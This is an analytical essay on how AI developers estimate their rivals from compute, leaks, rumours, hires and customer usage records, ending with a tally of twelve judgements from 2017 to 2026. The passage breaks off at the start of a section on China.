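Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, yet the US government's tests put Z.ai's GLM-5.2 only about six months behind OpenAI. Someone who judged Z.ai by its spending alone would have expected a much larger gap. Epoch also estimates that DeepSeek trained its R1 model with a tenth of the compute behind OpenAI's first reasoning model, though it calls the OpenAI figure speculative, and the number of chips DeepSeek owned is disputed.

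xAI provides the opposite test, a developer with plenty of compute. In September 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expected it to pass Meta and Anthropic in data centre capacity for a single training cluster, and suggested that its approach to reinforcement learning might let it leapfrog OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also saw weaknesses. The Decoder's *Semianalysis says Colossus 2 puts xAI ahead of Meta and Anthropic* lists high staff turnover, few business customers and a model, Grok 4, that was weaker than its competitors at coding.

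xAI got roughly the hardware that was forecast, but it did not take the forecast lead in models. In March 2026, Fortune reported that Musk had admitted xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it. He also acknowledged that Grok lagged behind its main competitors, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk is tearing xAI down to build it back up. Again*. By May the company had well over a million chips, but *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026) described it as having fallen behind other frontier models. Epoch thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size.

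SpaceX says in its filing that Grok reached frontier-level results on the GPQA Diamond science test sooner after its first release than other leading developers' models did. But that is only one test, and by 2026 it was easy to do well on. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 90% that year.

The evidence on xAI is still incomplete, because Colossus 2 passed a million H100-equivalents only in June 2026 and models trained on all of it are recent or still to come. xAI also made up ground over the summer. But between 2024 and mid-2026, a rival that used xAI's construction speed to predict how good its models would be would have overestimated them. The photographs from the plane showed some of xAI's resources, but not how well its researchers would use them.

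### OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic

Developers make such estimates of each other, but these estimates rarely become public. One became public in April 2026, after OpenAI sent its investors a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". According to Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, OpenAI put its own capacity at 1.9 GW in 2025, up from 0.6 GW in 2024, and Anthropic's at 1.4 GW. It expected Anthropic to reach 3 to 4 GW by the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 GW by the end of 2027, and said its own lead was widening.

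OpenAI had reasons to present the comparison this way. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) reported that OpenAI sent the memo after Anthropic had announced its Mythos model, while Anthropic was gaining ground and considering a public share offering. According to The Edge Singapore, the memo also cited the analyst Ben Thompson's suggestion that a shortage of compute might have influenced Anthropic's decision to limit Mythos to selected partners. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is withholding a model because it is dangerous or because it lacks the compute to run it for everyone, and the two explanations lead to different estimates of how soon the public will get the model.

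OpenAI was right that Anthropic was short of compute. Anthropic had been rationing access to its models, and its services sometimes went down. But the shortage eased faster than the memo implied. Within about a month, the SpaceX deal had added 300 MW, about a fifth of OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's capacity in 2025. Anthropic also announced agreements for up to 5 GW with Amazon and 5 GW with Google and Broadcom. By September, it had signed for at least 14.8 GW since the previous October, according to a tally by The Information that Parekh cites.

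These deals do not prove that OpenAI underestimated Anthropic, because most of the capacity does not exist yet. The Amazon agreement was to supply nearly 1 GW by the end of 2026, and the Google and Broadcom capacity starts to arrive only in 2027. If all of it arrives on time, the Amazon gigawatt, the first Colossus and about 1 GW rented from Microsoft would raise OpenAI's figure of 1.4 GW to roughly 3.7 GW, which is within the range OpenAI forecast for the end of 2026.

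OpenAI's own plans warrant the same caution. It told investors it planned to have 30 GW of capacity by 2030, about 16 times what it had in 2025. In the same week, it paused a data centre project in the United Kingdom, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tells investors its infrastructure gives it an edge over Anthropic*.

The memo's numbers may therefore be more reliable than the advantage OpenAI inferred from them. By the memo's estimates, OpenAI had about 1.4 times as much compute as Anthropic in 2025. By September 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, against more than $40 billion for OpenAI, though the two companies count revenue differently. In late 2026 their models shared the top of Epoch's capabilities index.

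## What do leaks, rumours, hires and usage records show about a rival?

To work out what a rival will do next, developers depend mostly on people, such as employees who change jobs, insiders who talk to reporters and bankers who work for both sides, because data centres and benchmark scores are poor guides. They can also look at their own customer records, because rivals often use their models.

### The rumour before ChatGPT

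OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) attributes the timing to a rumour. Earlier that month, OpenAI heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, immediately told staff to produce a competing one, according to four people familiar with the matter. One of them recalls the mood as "we got to ship this in two weeks" (full text carried by Inside Retail). OpenAI officials had previously considered launching an assistant in March 2023 with the company's next large model, GPT-4.

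*How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, a February 2023 New York Times article reprinted in Khaleej Times, supports part of this. It also describes a sudden order in mid-November to release a chatbot within two weeks. It says some executives feared that rivals would upstage them by releasing chatbots before GPT-4 came out, and that they also wanted users' feedback on an old model to help improve the new one. The article mentions Anthropic only as a start-up that was raising money. Two separate reports therefore support the claim that some executives feared rivals, but the claim that Anthropic in particular set off that fear rests on anonymous sources speaking more than three years later.

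The rumour was accurate about the product. Anthropic had already trained the first version of Claude, in early 2022 according to Reuters and by that summer according to Perrigo's TIME profile *Inside Anthropic*. But Anthropic had decided to keep Claude in-house for more safety testing. NDTV reported that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said on a podcast that the company feared a release would start an arms race and leave too little time to build the systems safely. Claude did not go on sale until March 2023.

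So OpenAI was right about Anthropic's capabilities, but wrong about its plans if it expected an imminent launch. The reports do not mention whether the rumour included a date. Hurrying may have made sense anyway, since a company with a working chatbot can change its mind and release it quickly. Amodei said Anthropic held Claude back to avoid a race, but if Reuters' sources are right, the rumour of its chatbot still made OpenAI move faster. Amodei told Perrigo he suspected that withholding Claude was the right decision, but said it was "not totally clear-cut".

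The order affected when OpenAI released a product, not how capable its models were. Staff updated an unreleased chatbot that ran on an improved version of GPT-3, a 2020 model, while GPT-4 was almost ready. A rival that assumed ChatGPT was the best OpenAI could do would have underestimated the company.

Rumours also travel through advisers. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and the sales were so large that they had to use some of the same banks. Executives at both companies pressed their advisers for information about the other's plans, and some banks put up internal barriers between the two teams. As late as May, many advisers wrongly expected OpenAI to take the first formal step. Anthropic announced its filing on 1 June, and OpenAI followed a week later.

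### Two leaks and the models that followed

Leaks often involve documents, which outsiders can later compare with what the company releases. Some leaked documents describe a model, while others only record an opinion, like the 2023 memo in which a Google employee argued that the company had "no moat".

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and then took him back within days. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) reported that several researchers had written to the board beforehand about a discovery that they said could threaten humanity. One source described a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star"), which some at OpenAI thought could be a breakthrough towards AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Q* could reportedly solve some mathematics problems at grade-school level. Reuters had not seen the letter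 and could not verify the claims about Q*. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery Q-Star* reported that a source had told The Verge the board never received such a letter.

Nearly ten months later, on 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. OpenAI had called the model Strawberry internally, according to Metz (2024), *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning*. Strawberry was a new name for Q*, according to Buntz (2024), *OpenAI's 'Strawberry' AI*. o1 solved 83% of the problems on a mathematics exam, against 13% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI Project Strawberry model has arrived*.

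If Q* did become o1, the leak was right about the most important point, that OpenAI had found a way to make its models much better at reasoning. But it was a poor guide to how much better. A rival would have expected far more than o1 if it focused on the reported threat to humanity, and less if it focused on grade-school mathematics. The leak also gave no indication of the release date.

Anthropic seems to have responded to OpenAI's product rather than to the leak about Q*. Reuters' 2026 story reports that Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models around late 2024, after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. By then, the reports about Q* were about a year old. Anthropic may have done some work on reasoning before the move.

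The leak about Claude Mythos was much more detailed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*, reported on 26 March that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files publicly accessible because its blog software made uploads public by default. According to one file, a draft announcement, Anthropic had finished training Mythos, which was larger than its Opus models and scored "dramatically higher" than Opus 4.6 in coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. The draft also described Mythos as expensive to run and included a plan to give it first to organisations that could use it to strengthen their software against attack. Anthropic confirmed that the model existed and called it "a step change".

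The draft described Anthropic's plan accurately. The company gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations first. In June it put a model of the same class on general sale with restrictions (Mallett, 2026, *Anthropic Debuts New "Safe" Mythos AI Model*).

The draft's claims about ability are harder to check. Anthropic had described Mythos as "far ahead" of any other model in cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, published in June, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Masnick and Gellis (2026), of the technology blog Techdirt, placed Anthropic's warnings somewhere between marketing hype and proper caution, and had heard from people in the industry that the tool was useful but "not magical". Because a draft announcement is meant to impress customers, it is better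 evidence of a company's plans than of its model's ability.

The leak also came late, a month after Anthropic's staff had started using Mythos Preview and only 12 days before the restricted launch.

One version of the draft used the name Mythos and another used Capybara, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026), so a careless reader could have counted two models. Within 48 hours, people on social media were making the unverified claim that Mythos had 10 trillion parameters, according to solomonneas.dev's *Claude Mythos*.

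Within days, Anthropic made another mistake and published the source code of Claude Code, its popular programming tool (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*). Rivals could study how Anthropic directs a model through a long programming task, but they could not learn how good its next model would be, because that ability lies in the model's parameters and not in the tool.

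### Hints from the company itself

Companies can gain from rumours about their own strength, which may attract investors and recruits. The day before the board dismissed him in 2023, Altman told a summit that he had been in the room four times when OpenAI pushed back "the veil of ignorance", most recently in the previous couple of weeks. In August 2024, five weeks before o1 came out, he posted "i love summer in the garden" on X. The post set off speculation about Strawberry, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI Project Strawberry*. Neither hint was specific enough to check, so rivals could interpret them in many ways.

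Altman has also tried to make OpenAI look less successful. In December 2022, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had passed one million users. Days later, the company's president, Greg Brockman, tweeted that the number had reached two million. Altman asked him to delete the tweet, two people told the New York Times. He worried that too much hype could bring a regulatory backlash or raise expectations for later models. A rival therefore can't correct for publicity just by assuming that every company exaggerates.

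Internal memos about competitors can mislead too. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told employees in a memo that OpenAI considered Anthropic's reported finances inflated. Two people told Reuters, which saw the memo, that Dresser wanted to reassure staff demoralised by Anthropic's rapid growth. The memo is good evidence that OpenAI was worried about Anthropic, but weaker evidence of Anthropic's real revenue.

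### What people take to a new employer

Researchers who change jobs may use their general skill and experience, but not their old employer's code, documents or trade secrets, even if they have memorised them. California, where many AI developers are based, generally does not enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. But researchers also remember which experiments failed, and this knowledge can save a new employer months of work and is very hard to trace.

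Amodei was OpenAI's vice president for research when he and six senior colleagues resigned in late 2020 to start Anthropic, and seven more OpenAI employees soon followed, according to Perrigo. At OpenAI, Amodei had helped discover the scaling laws, which showed that models improve predictably with more data and compute. Less than two years after he left, Anthropic had about 50 people and a chatbot good enough to alarm OpenAI. Anyone who judged Anthropic by its size would have underestimated it, and a list of its staff would have been a better guide.

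In September 2025, xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of stealing trade secrets through the people it hired. xAI pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). It accused two of them of taking source code while they were in contact with an OpenAI recruiter. It did not allege that the recruiter had told them to, according to Engadget's *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed*. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 because xAI had not alleged any misconduct by OpenAI itself, but she let xAI try again.

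xAI's second attempt centred on a presentation that one of its former senior engineers, Xuechen Li, gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin dismissed this version for good on 15 June. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) summarises her reasoning. Employers routinely ask candidates about their past work, and nobody could infer from this that OpenAI had pushed Li to reveal anything confidential. Sarah Tishler, a lawyer whose comments appear in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler quoted in Ars Technica article about xAI v OpenAI lawsuit*, explained that federal law required xAI to show that OpenAI had actually received and used its secrets.

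After the rulings, developers can still lawfully learn about rivals by interviewing their staff without hiring them. OpenAI says that Li never worked there and that it never acquired any of xAI's secrets. The court ruled only that xAI's allegations were not enough, and did not establish what OpenAI's interviewers learned. xAI is suing Li separately, and he denies wrongdoing.

Both companies drew conclusions about each other from these moves. xAI argued that OpenAI wanted Li because it was "lagging" in reinforcement learning and knew its next ChatGPT update "could not compete" with xAI's Grok 4 on complex reasoning. OpenAI's lawyers replied that xAI was "failing in the marketplace and hemorrhaging talent". Each side was trying to win a lawsuit, but later events fitted OpenAI's description better, since Musk acknowledged in March 2026 that Grok was behind its main competitors. Hiring a specialist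 is poor evidence that a company is weak in that field, because companies also hire in the areas where they are strongest.

A rival can gain far more information from stolen material than from what a new hire remembers. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But a company usually learns of a theft only if it catches someone, so it can't tell how much a rival has gained from theft.

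### Rivals as customers

A developer can record the account, payment method, network address, time and text of each request made to a model on its servers. Anthropic drew on such records in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which reported that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China. The company concluded that they were using the answers for distillation. It said it had traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and had matched Moonshot's traffic to the public profiles of senior staff.

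| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main skills targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers for reinforcement learning |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | agent tasks, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding by agents, use of software tools |

Usage records contain details that benchmarks and satellite images can't supply. Anthropic saw that DeepSeek was using Claude to grade answers, which in effect made Claude part of a training process. Anthropic also spotted MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic therefore knew that a rival was training a model, which skills it wanted and how fast it could change course.

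Moonshot's requests also hinted at what was coming. When it announced Kimi K3 five months later, 24 of the 35 benchmarks it reported tested vision or agent tasks, both of which Anthropic had listed among the requests' targets. Cybersecurity, where K3 was well behind, was not on Anthropic's list. This is only one case, and every developer was working on agents that year.

The number of exchanges, however, is a poor measure of a developer's strength. DeepSeek made only about 1% of them, but its V4 Pro matched OpenAI's GPT-5 in US government tests that spring. DeepSeek may have relied more on its own methods or collected more from other companies, whose records Anthropic can't see.

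OpenAI had made its own accusation against DeepSeek on 12 February, in a memo to a US House committee on competition with China. According to Reuters' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* (2026), OpenAI wrote that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had disguised where their requests came from, and that employees had written code to collect the outputs of OpenAI's models automatically. The memo also covered unauthorised resellers, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank that favours tougher measures against China. OpenAI had made a similar complaint after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025.

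On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA extended the accusation to six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. They argued that distillation was "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They said Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. The agencies were more careful about Beijing's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

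Moonshot allegedly drew on 18 American models, including Claude Fable 5, for Kimi K2 and K3, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. But Moonshot announced K3 only five weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5, so most of K3's ability probably came from other sources, perhaps including older American models.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson described distillation as a common and neutral technique and said some American companies had disclosed distilling a large number of Chinese models. These remarks defend the practice but don't deny that the six companies used it. The foreign ministry similarly rejected the accusations, according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded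 accusations and smears* (2026). The Next Web reported that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

The accusations also have weaknesses. Many people in China reach Claude through resellers that hide where requests come from, and Lawfare, a website on law and national security, lists students, professors, software developers and hobbyists among their customers. Anthropic found one network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation traffic with unrelated requests, so any count of a rival's exchanges may include other people's. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it supports American limits on chip exports to China and argued that people wrongly take Chinese progress as proof that the limits don't work. It described its records but did not publish them, so outsiders can't check how it identified each company.

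Even complete usage records would not show how strong a rival is, because a developer can see which answers the rival collected but not what it did with them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that models that depend on distillation may not keep up as American companies get better at blocking it. That forecast is about future models, and a developer deciding what to do next month needs to know how good the current ones are.

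Chinese companies that publish their models' parameters don't get the same view of their rivals. An American developer can download an open-weight model and study or distil it on its own computers without the Chinese developer knowing.

The American agencies also suggested that companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, without telling them. The Next Web points out that ordinary customers wrongly suspected of distilling would get worse answers too. A rival that tests an American model through disguised accounts might also unknowingly measure a degraded version and underestimate the American company's lead.

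## How often have developers overestimated or underestimated their rivals?

Nobody seems to have systematically counted how often developers overestimate or underestimate their rivals. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists as open questions how good Chinese companies' models are, how strong their teams are and how much compute they have. Anyone counting errors would first need answers to questions like these.

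The available evidence is scattered emails, memos and public remarks in which people at technology companies judged a rival. Twelve of these judgements, from 2017 to 2026, are clear enough to compare with later events. The twelve exclude OpenAI's response to the rumour about Anthropic's chatbot and its estimate of DeepSeek before the R1 model.

### "Certain failure"

In July 2017 OpenAI was a non-profit laboratory with 55 staff and about 600 GPUs, the chips that developers use to train models. Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, emailed Elon Musk, its co-chair, to propose raising the number to 5,000. He estimated that Google Brain, then one of Google's two main AI laboratories, had around 100,000 GPUs and that Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. He did not explain where these figures came from. OpenAI (2024) published the email during a legal dispute with Musk, but nothing in the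 correspondence confirms or refutes his estimates.

Six months later Andrej Karpathy, who led AI at Tesla, sent Musk a chart of papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Google had 83, and the next four institutions, all universities, had between 20 and 30 each. Karpathy called the chart "an imperfect measure", since some companies might care less about publishing. According to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Musk forwarded it to OpenAI's leaders 42 minutes later and wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He said everyone except Google would become irrelevant without immediate and dramatic action.

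Greg Brockman, another founder, replied that evening and proposed a different measure. OpenAI did not encourage its staff to write papers, so counting papers would miss most of its work. Brockman instead counted demonstrations of working systems and found two major ones in five years. One was AlphaZero, from DeepMind, Google's other AI laboratory. The other was OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2.

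Karpathy's next argument was better than the chart. He suspected that progress depended mainly on compute and that any company could quickly copy a published method, which favoured the richest. DeepMind had spent about $250 million on operations in 2016, not counting compute, and its parent company had earned about $20 billion. Karpathy thought OpenAI's most promising option was to attach itself to Tesla, and Musk forwarded the message to Sutskever and Brockman, writing that Karpathy was "exactly right". In December 2018 Musk put OpenAI's chance of being relevant without a dramatic change in execution and resources at "0%. Not 1%."

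The two men were mostly right about Google but wrong about OpenAI, which set up a for-profit arm in March 2019 and received $1 billion from Microsoft that year and at least $10 billion more later. Cai (2026) reports in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* that ChatGPT's launch in 2022 jolted Google. OpenAI and Anthropic, which was founded after Musk wrote his email, have the strongest claims to the top position at the end of 2026.

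Musk could reply that his warning was conditional and that OpenAI did change dramatically. But he had also written that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately". Microsoft's first investment, $1 billion, was well short of that. Musk also had a motive to be pessimistic, because he wanted OpenAI to join Tesla. Some of the pessimism may have been policy, since in 2016 he had told OpenAI's founders that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors".

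### Rivals that executives dismissed

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, made the opposite mistake and underestimated rivals. In a June 2019 email to the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Bill Gates, with the subject line "thoughts on OpenAI", he wrote that he had been wrong to be "highly dismissive" of rivals' work, apparently including DeepMind's on the board game Go. Confino (2024), in *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*, reports that the email came to light in the US government's antitrust case against Google.

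Scott changed his mind when he considered what it would take to match Google, which had built infrastructure for training language models that Microsoft could not easily replicate. Microsoft needed about six months to train one such model because its infrastructure "wasn't up to the task". Scott concluded that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning. Trying to match Google's work gave him better evidence of its lead than watching DeepMind's programs play games.

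The second estimate cannot be checked, because Microsoft invested in OpenAI that same year instead of trying to catch up alone. Nadella had copied the finance chief on his reply to Scott's email, writing that this was "why I want us to do this". Scott was supporting a very large investment, and describing his own earlier scepticism made the case more persuasive.

In a memo leaked in May 2023, a Google employee wrote that the company had "no moat". The employee argued that open-source developers, many of them hobbyists adapting a model from Meta, were improving so quickly that they would outcompete both Google and OpenAI. Three and a half years later, open-weight models are still months behind the best closed ones, and well-funded Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models. The employee therefore overestimated how capable these rivals would become and misjudged who they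 would be.

The memo has held up better on price and popularity. *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026) reports that cheap Chinese models were quickly winning American customers in June 2026. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was among the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, which offers more than 400.

In June 2023, at an event in Delhi, an investor asked Sam Altman whether a small team with about $10 million could build a serious large model. Altman said it was "totally hopeless" to compete with OpenAI, but that it was the team's job to try anyway. Many people later quoted the remark as a failed prediction because DeepSeek, with far less compute, matched some of OpenAI's models. But DeepSeek had many more chips and staff than the team the investor described. Altman may have been right about such a team, though he was wrong if he meant that only the richest few companies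 could compete.

### Alarms at Google and OpenAI

No estimate of OpenAI that Google wrote before ChatGPT is known, so one has to infer its view from its reaction. The launch "caught Google off guard", according to Cai, and Google declared a "code red", an internal emergency. In 2023 it merged Google Brain and DeepMind. Google may have misjudged the product more than the model. ChatGPT ran on an updated version of an older model, so Google could have known roughly how good OpenAI's models were without foreseeing that millions of people would want to talk to one.

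Google then feared for its search business, and so far that fear looks excessive. *Nothing is on Fire at Google* (Dias, 2026) reports that revenue from Search and related services rose 17% in the second quarter of 2026, to $63.3 billion. Microsoft's Bing, which adopted OpenAI's technology in February 2023, has 4.5% of the world's searches. But Google's search business might have suffered if the company hadn't added AI answers to its results pages. Dias, who has worked in search for 20 years, thinks the real threat is an assistant that completes the user's whole task without ever showing a results page.

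Google next misjudged which ability would matter. In the summer of 2025, it was preoccupied with protecting search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, according to Nolan (2026) in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. Nolan's source, an engineer at Google DeepMind, said that rivals were meanwhile pulling ahead in coding and agents. A year later, coding tools had become the basis for products aimed at people who don't write code.

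This may not have been purely an error of judgement, since a company can recognise a rival's progress and still fail to agree on a response. Two of Cai's sources blame the lack of resources for coding on a shortage of compute and disagreements between Gemini's project leaders.

The mistake did not show for a few months. In November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 briefly overtook its competitors, and in December Altman declared a "code red" of his own. He ordered staff to improve ChatGPT because of Gemini's surge and Anthropic's rapid growth, according to Telecom Live's *When Elon Musk told Sam Altman that OpenAI is on path*. His assessment of these rivals was sound. In February 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro led the Artificial Analysis index for a few weeks, four points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 and at less than half the cost. Dias also cites a US survey panel in which Gemini's share of questions put to AI assistants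 rose from 17% in January to 30% in June, while ChatGPT's fell from 70% to 50%.

But anyone who expected Google to stay ahead was wrong within months. In April, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told staff to "urgently bridge the gap" with Claude in coding by agents. The company's own tests showed the same weakness, and it delayed its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, by two months. The head of Artificial Analysis told Nolan that by August, Google's strongest released model was behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese developers. Brin was therefore right about Anthropic. He had unusually good evidence, because Google could test its unreleased model against rivals' released ones.

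On 5 August, Google replaced the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, with his deputy, Koray Kavukcuoglu. Cai reports that some observers wondered whether Google was leaving the race, although people inside the company described a push to regain the lead. On 28 September, Dias, who had bet on Google for years, announced that its chances of leading were slim. Two days later, Google unveiled Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*).

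Within a month, on 28 October, Google was first again, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). On 18 November, Google's newest model was third, behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Dias had looked badly wrong after the first ranking, but looked much less so after the second.

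### A forecast that is still open

On 5 May 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke with JPMorgan head Jamie Dimon at a financial industry event. Amodei said an earlier Anthropic model had found roughly 20 security flaws in the Firefox web browser and Mythos had now found almost 300, according to Fortune (2026). Mythos had also found tens of thousands in other software, most of them still unfixed. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities* reports that he put Chinese models six to 12 months behind Anthropic's and told companies they had about that long to repair their software before the Chinese models caught up.

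Amodei used the lag between Chinese developers and the leaders to estimate that a Chinese model should match Mythos between November 2026 and May 2027. This method works if the target stays fixed at Mythos's level and Chinese developers cover the distance in about the time it took the leaders. Two other forecasts are similar. scaling01's extrapolation gave March 2027, and Jie Tang of Z.ai predicted a Chinese equivalent of Claude Fable 5 before the first quarter of 2027.

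Early evidence on Amodei's estimate was mixed. In June, security researchers told the Wall Street Journal that GLM-5.2 was on par with Mythos in some bug-finding tasks, though it still trailed American models in other areas. This would make his estimate too cautious. In July tests by UK AISI and CAISI, however, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Finding a flaw and building a working attack on it are different skills, and a forecast that Chinese models will "catch up" could refer to either.

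By October, Epoch AI put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. That lag goes back to March or April, close to Mythos Preview's restricted launch on 7 April. The estimate is too rough to show whether GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos's level, and the window does not close until May 2027.

Amodei also had a reason to give a short deadline, since he wanted companies to fix their software quickly. Nine days later, while President Trump was visiting China and Congress was debating limits on chip exports, Anthropic published a paper urging Washington to close loopholes in those limits. According to The Decoder (2026), Anthropic argued that the United States could secure a lasting advantage through 2028 if it acted now. The two claims are compatible, since Chinese models could reach Mythos's level while American ones moved further ahead. But the first makes Chinese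 developers look close and the second makes a lasting American lead look achievable, and each supported what Anthropic was asking for at the time.

### The count

All but two of the twelve judgements were private when people made them. Altman's 2023 remark and Amodei's forecast are the exceptions.

| Date | Who judged whom | Judgement and evidence | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | Sutskever (OpenAI) on Google | Google Brain has about 100,000 GPUs; source unknown | No figure to check it against | Unknown |
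| January 2018 | Musk (OpenAI) on Google | OpenAI faces "certain failure"; conference papers and Google's wealth | OpenAI surprised Google in 2022 and leads it in 2026 | Overestimate |
| Before June 2019 | Scott (Microsoft) on DeepMind and others | Not serious; game-playing programs | Scott found Microsoft far behind | Underestimate |
| June 2019 | Scott on Google and others | Microsoft is "multiple years behind"; its own training problems | Microsoft invested in OpenAI | Untestable |
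| Before November 2022 | Google on OpenAI | No sign that it expected a hit; inferred from its reaction | ChatGPT | Underestimate |
| December 2022 | Google on OpenAI | A threat to Search; ChatGPT's launch | Search revenue still growing in 2026 | Overestimate so far |
| May 2023 | Google employee on open-source developers | They will outcompete Google and OpenAI; hobbyists' rapid progress | Open-weight models still months behind | Overestimate |
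| June 2023 | Altman (OpenAI) on small teams | "Totally hopeless"; a $10 million budget | Depends on how one reads the remark | Unclear |
| Summer 2025 | Google on OpenAI and Anthropic | Chat matters more than coding; inferred from priorities | Rivals' coding tools became central | Underestimate |
| December 2025 | Altman on Google and Anthropic | "Code red"; Gemini 3's scores and user growth | Gemini gained users and led again in February | None |
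| April 2026 | Brin (Google) on Anthropic | Claude is well ahead in coding; comparison of models | Google's next flagship fell short in coding | None |
| May 2026 | Amodei (Anthropic) on Chinese developers | They will match Mythos in six to 12 months; current lag | Window open until May 2027 | Open |

Eight of the twelve cases have a known outcome. Three were overestimates, three were underestimates and two were right. The least certain overestimate is Google's fear for Search, which may yet prove justified, and the least certain underestimate is its neglect of coding, which a shortage of chips may explain. Without those two, the errors still split evenly.

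Six errors are far too few to show whether developers tend to overestimate or underestimate their rivals. Even if the six were a random sample, three overestimates would be compatible with a true share of overestimates anywhere from about 12% to 88%, at 95% confidence. The errors are also not independent, because four of the six come from people at Google.

### How the estimates became public

Four of the judgements became public through legal disputes and six through leaks or reporters' sources. OpenAI published Musk's emails because they helped its case against him. It had no reason to publish messages in which somebody judged Google correctly. Companies probably make accurate estimates routinely, such as that a rival will release a slightly better model in the spring, and nobody leaks those. The table's error rate, six out of eight, is therefore very weak evidence of how often developers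 are wrong.

Selection can also affect the direction of the recorded errors. People remember that executives dismissed OpenAI because OpenAI succeeded. Executives have presumably dismissed many other start-ups that went on to fail, but those correct judgements do not make good stories. The record therefore overrepresents underestimates of companies that later became famous. Lawsuits may bias it differently, since each side publishes whatever embarrasses the other.

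The two "code reds" are hard to judge for a different reason, because an alarm is meant to change what happens next. If OpenAI's staff improved ChatGPT because of Altman's order, the later results make the threat from Gemini in December 2025 look smaller than it was, so the order can look like an overestimate even though it worked.

### Have the errors about China run one way?

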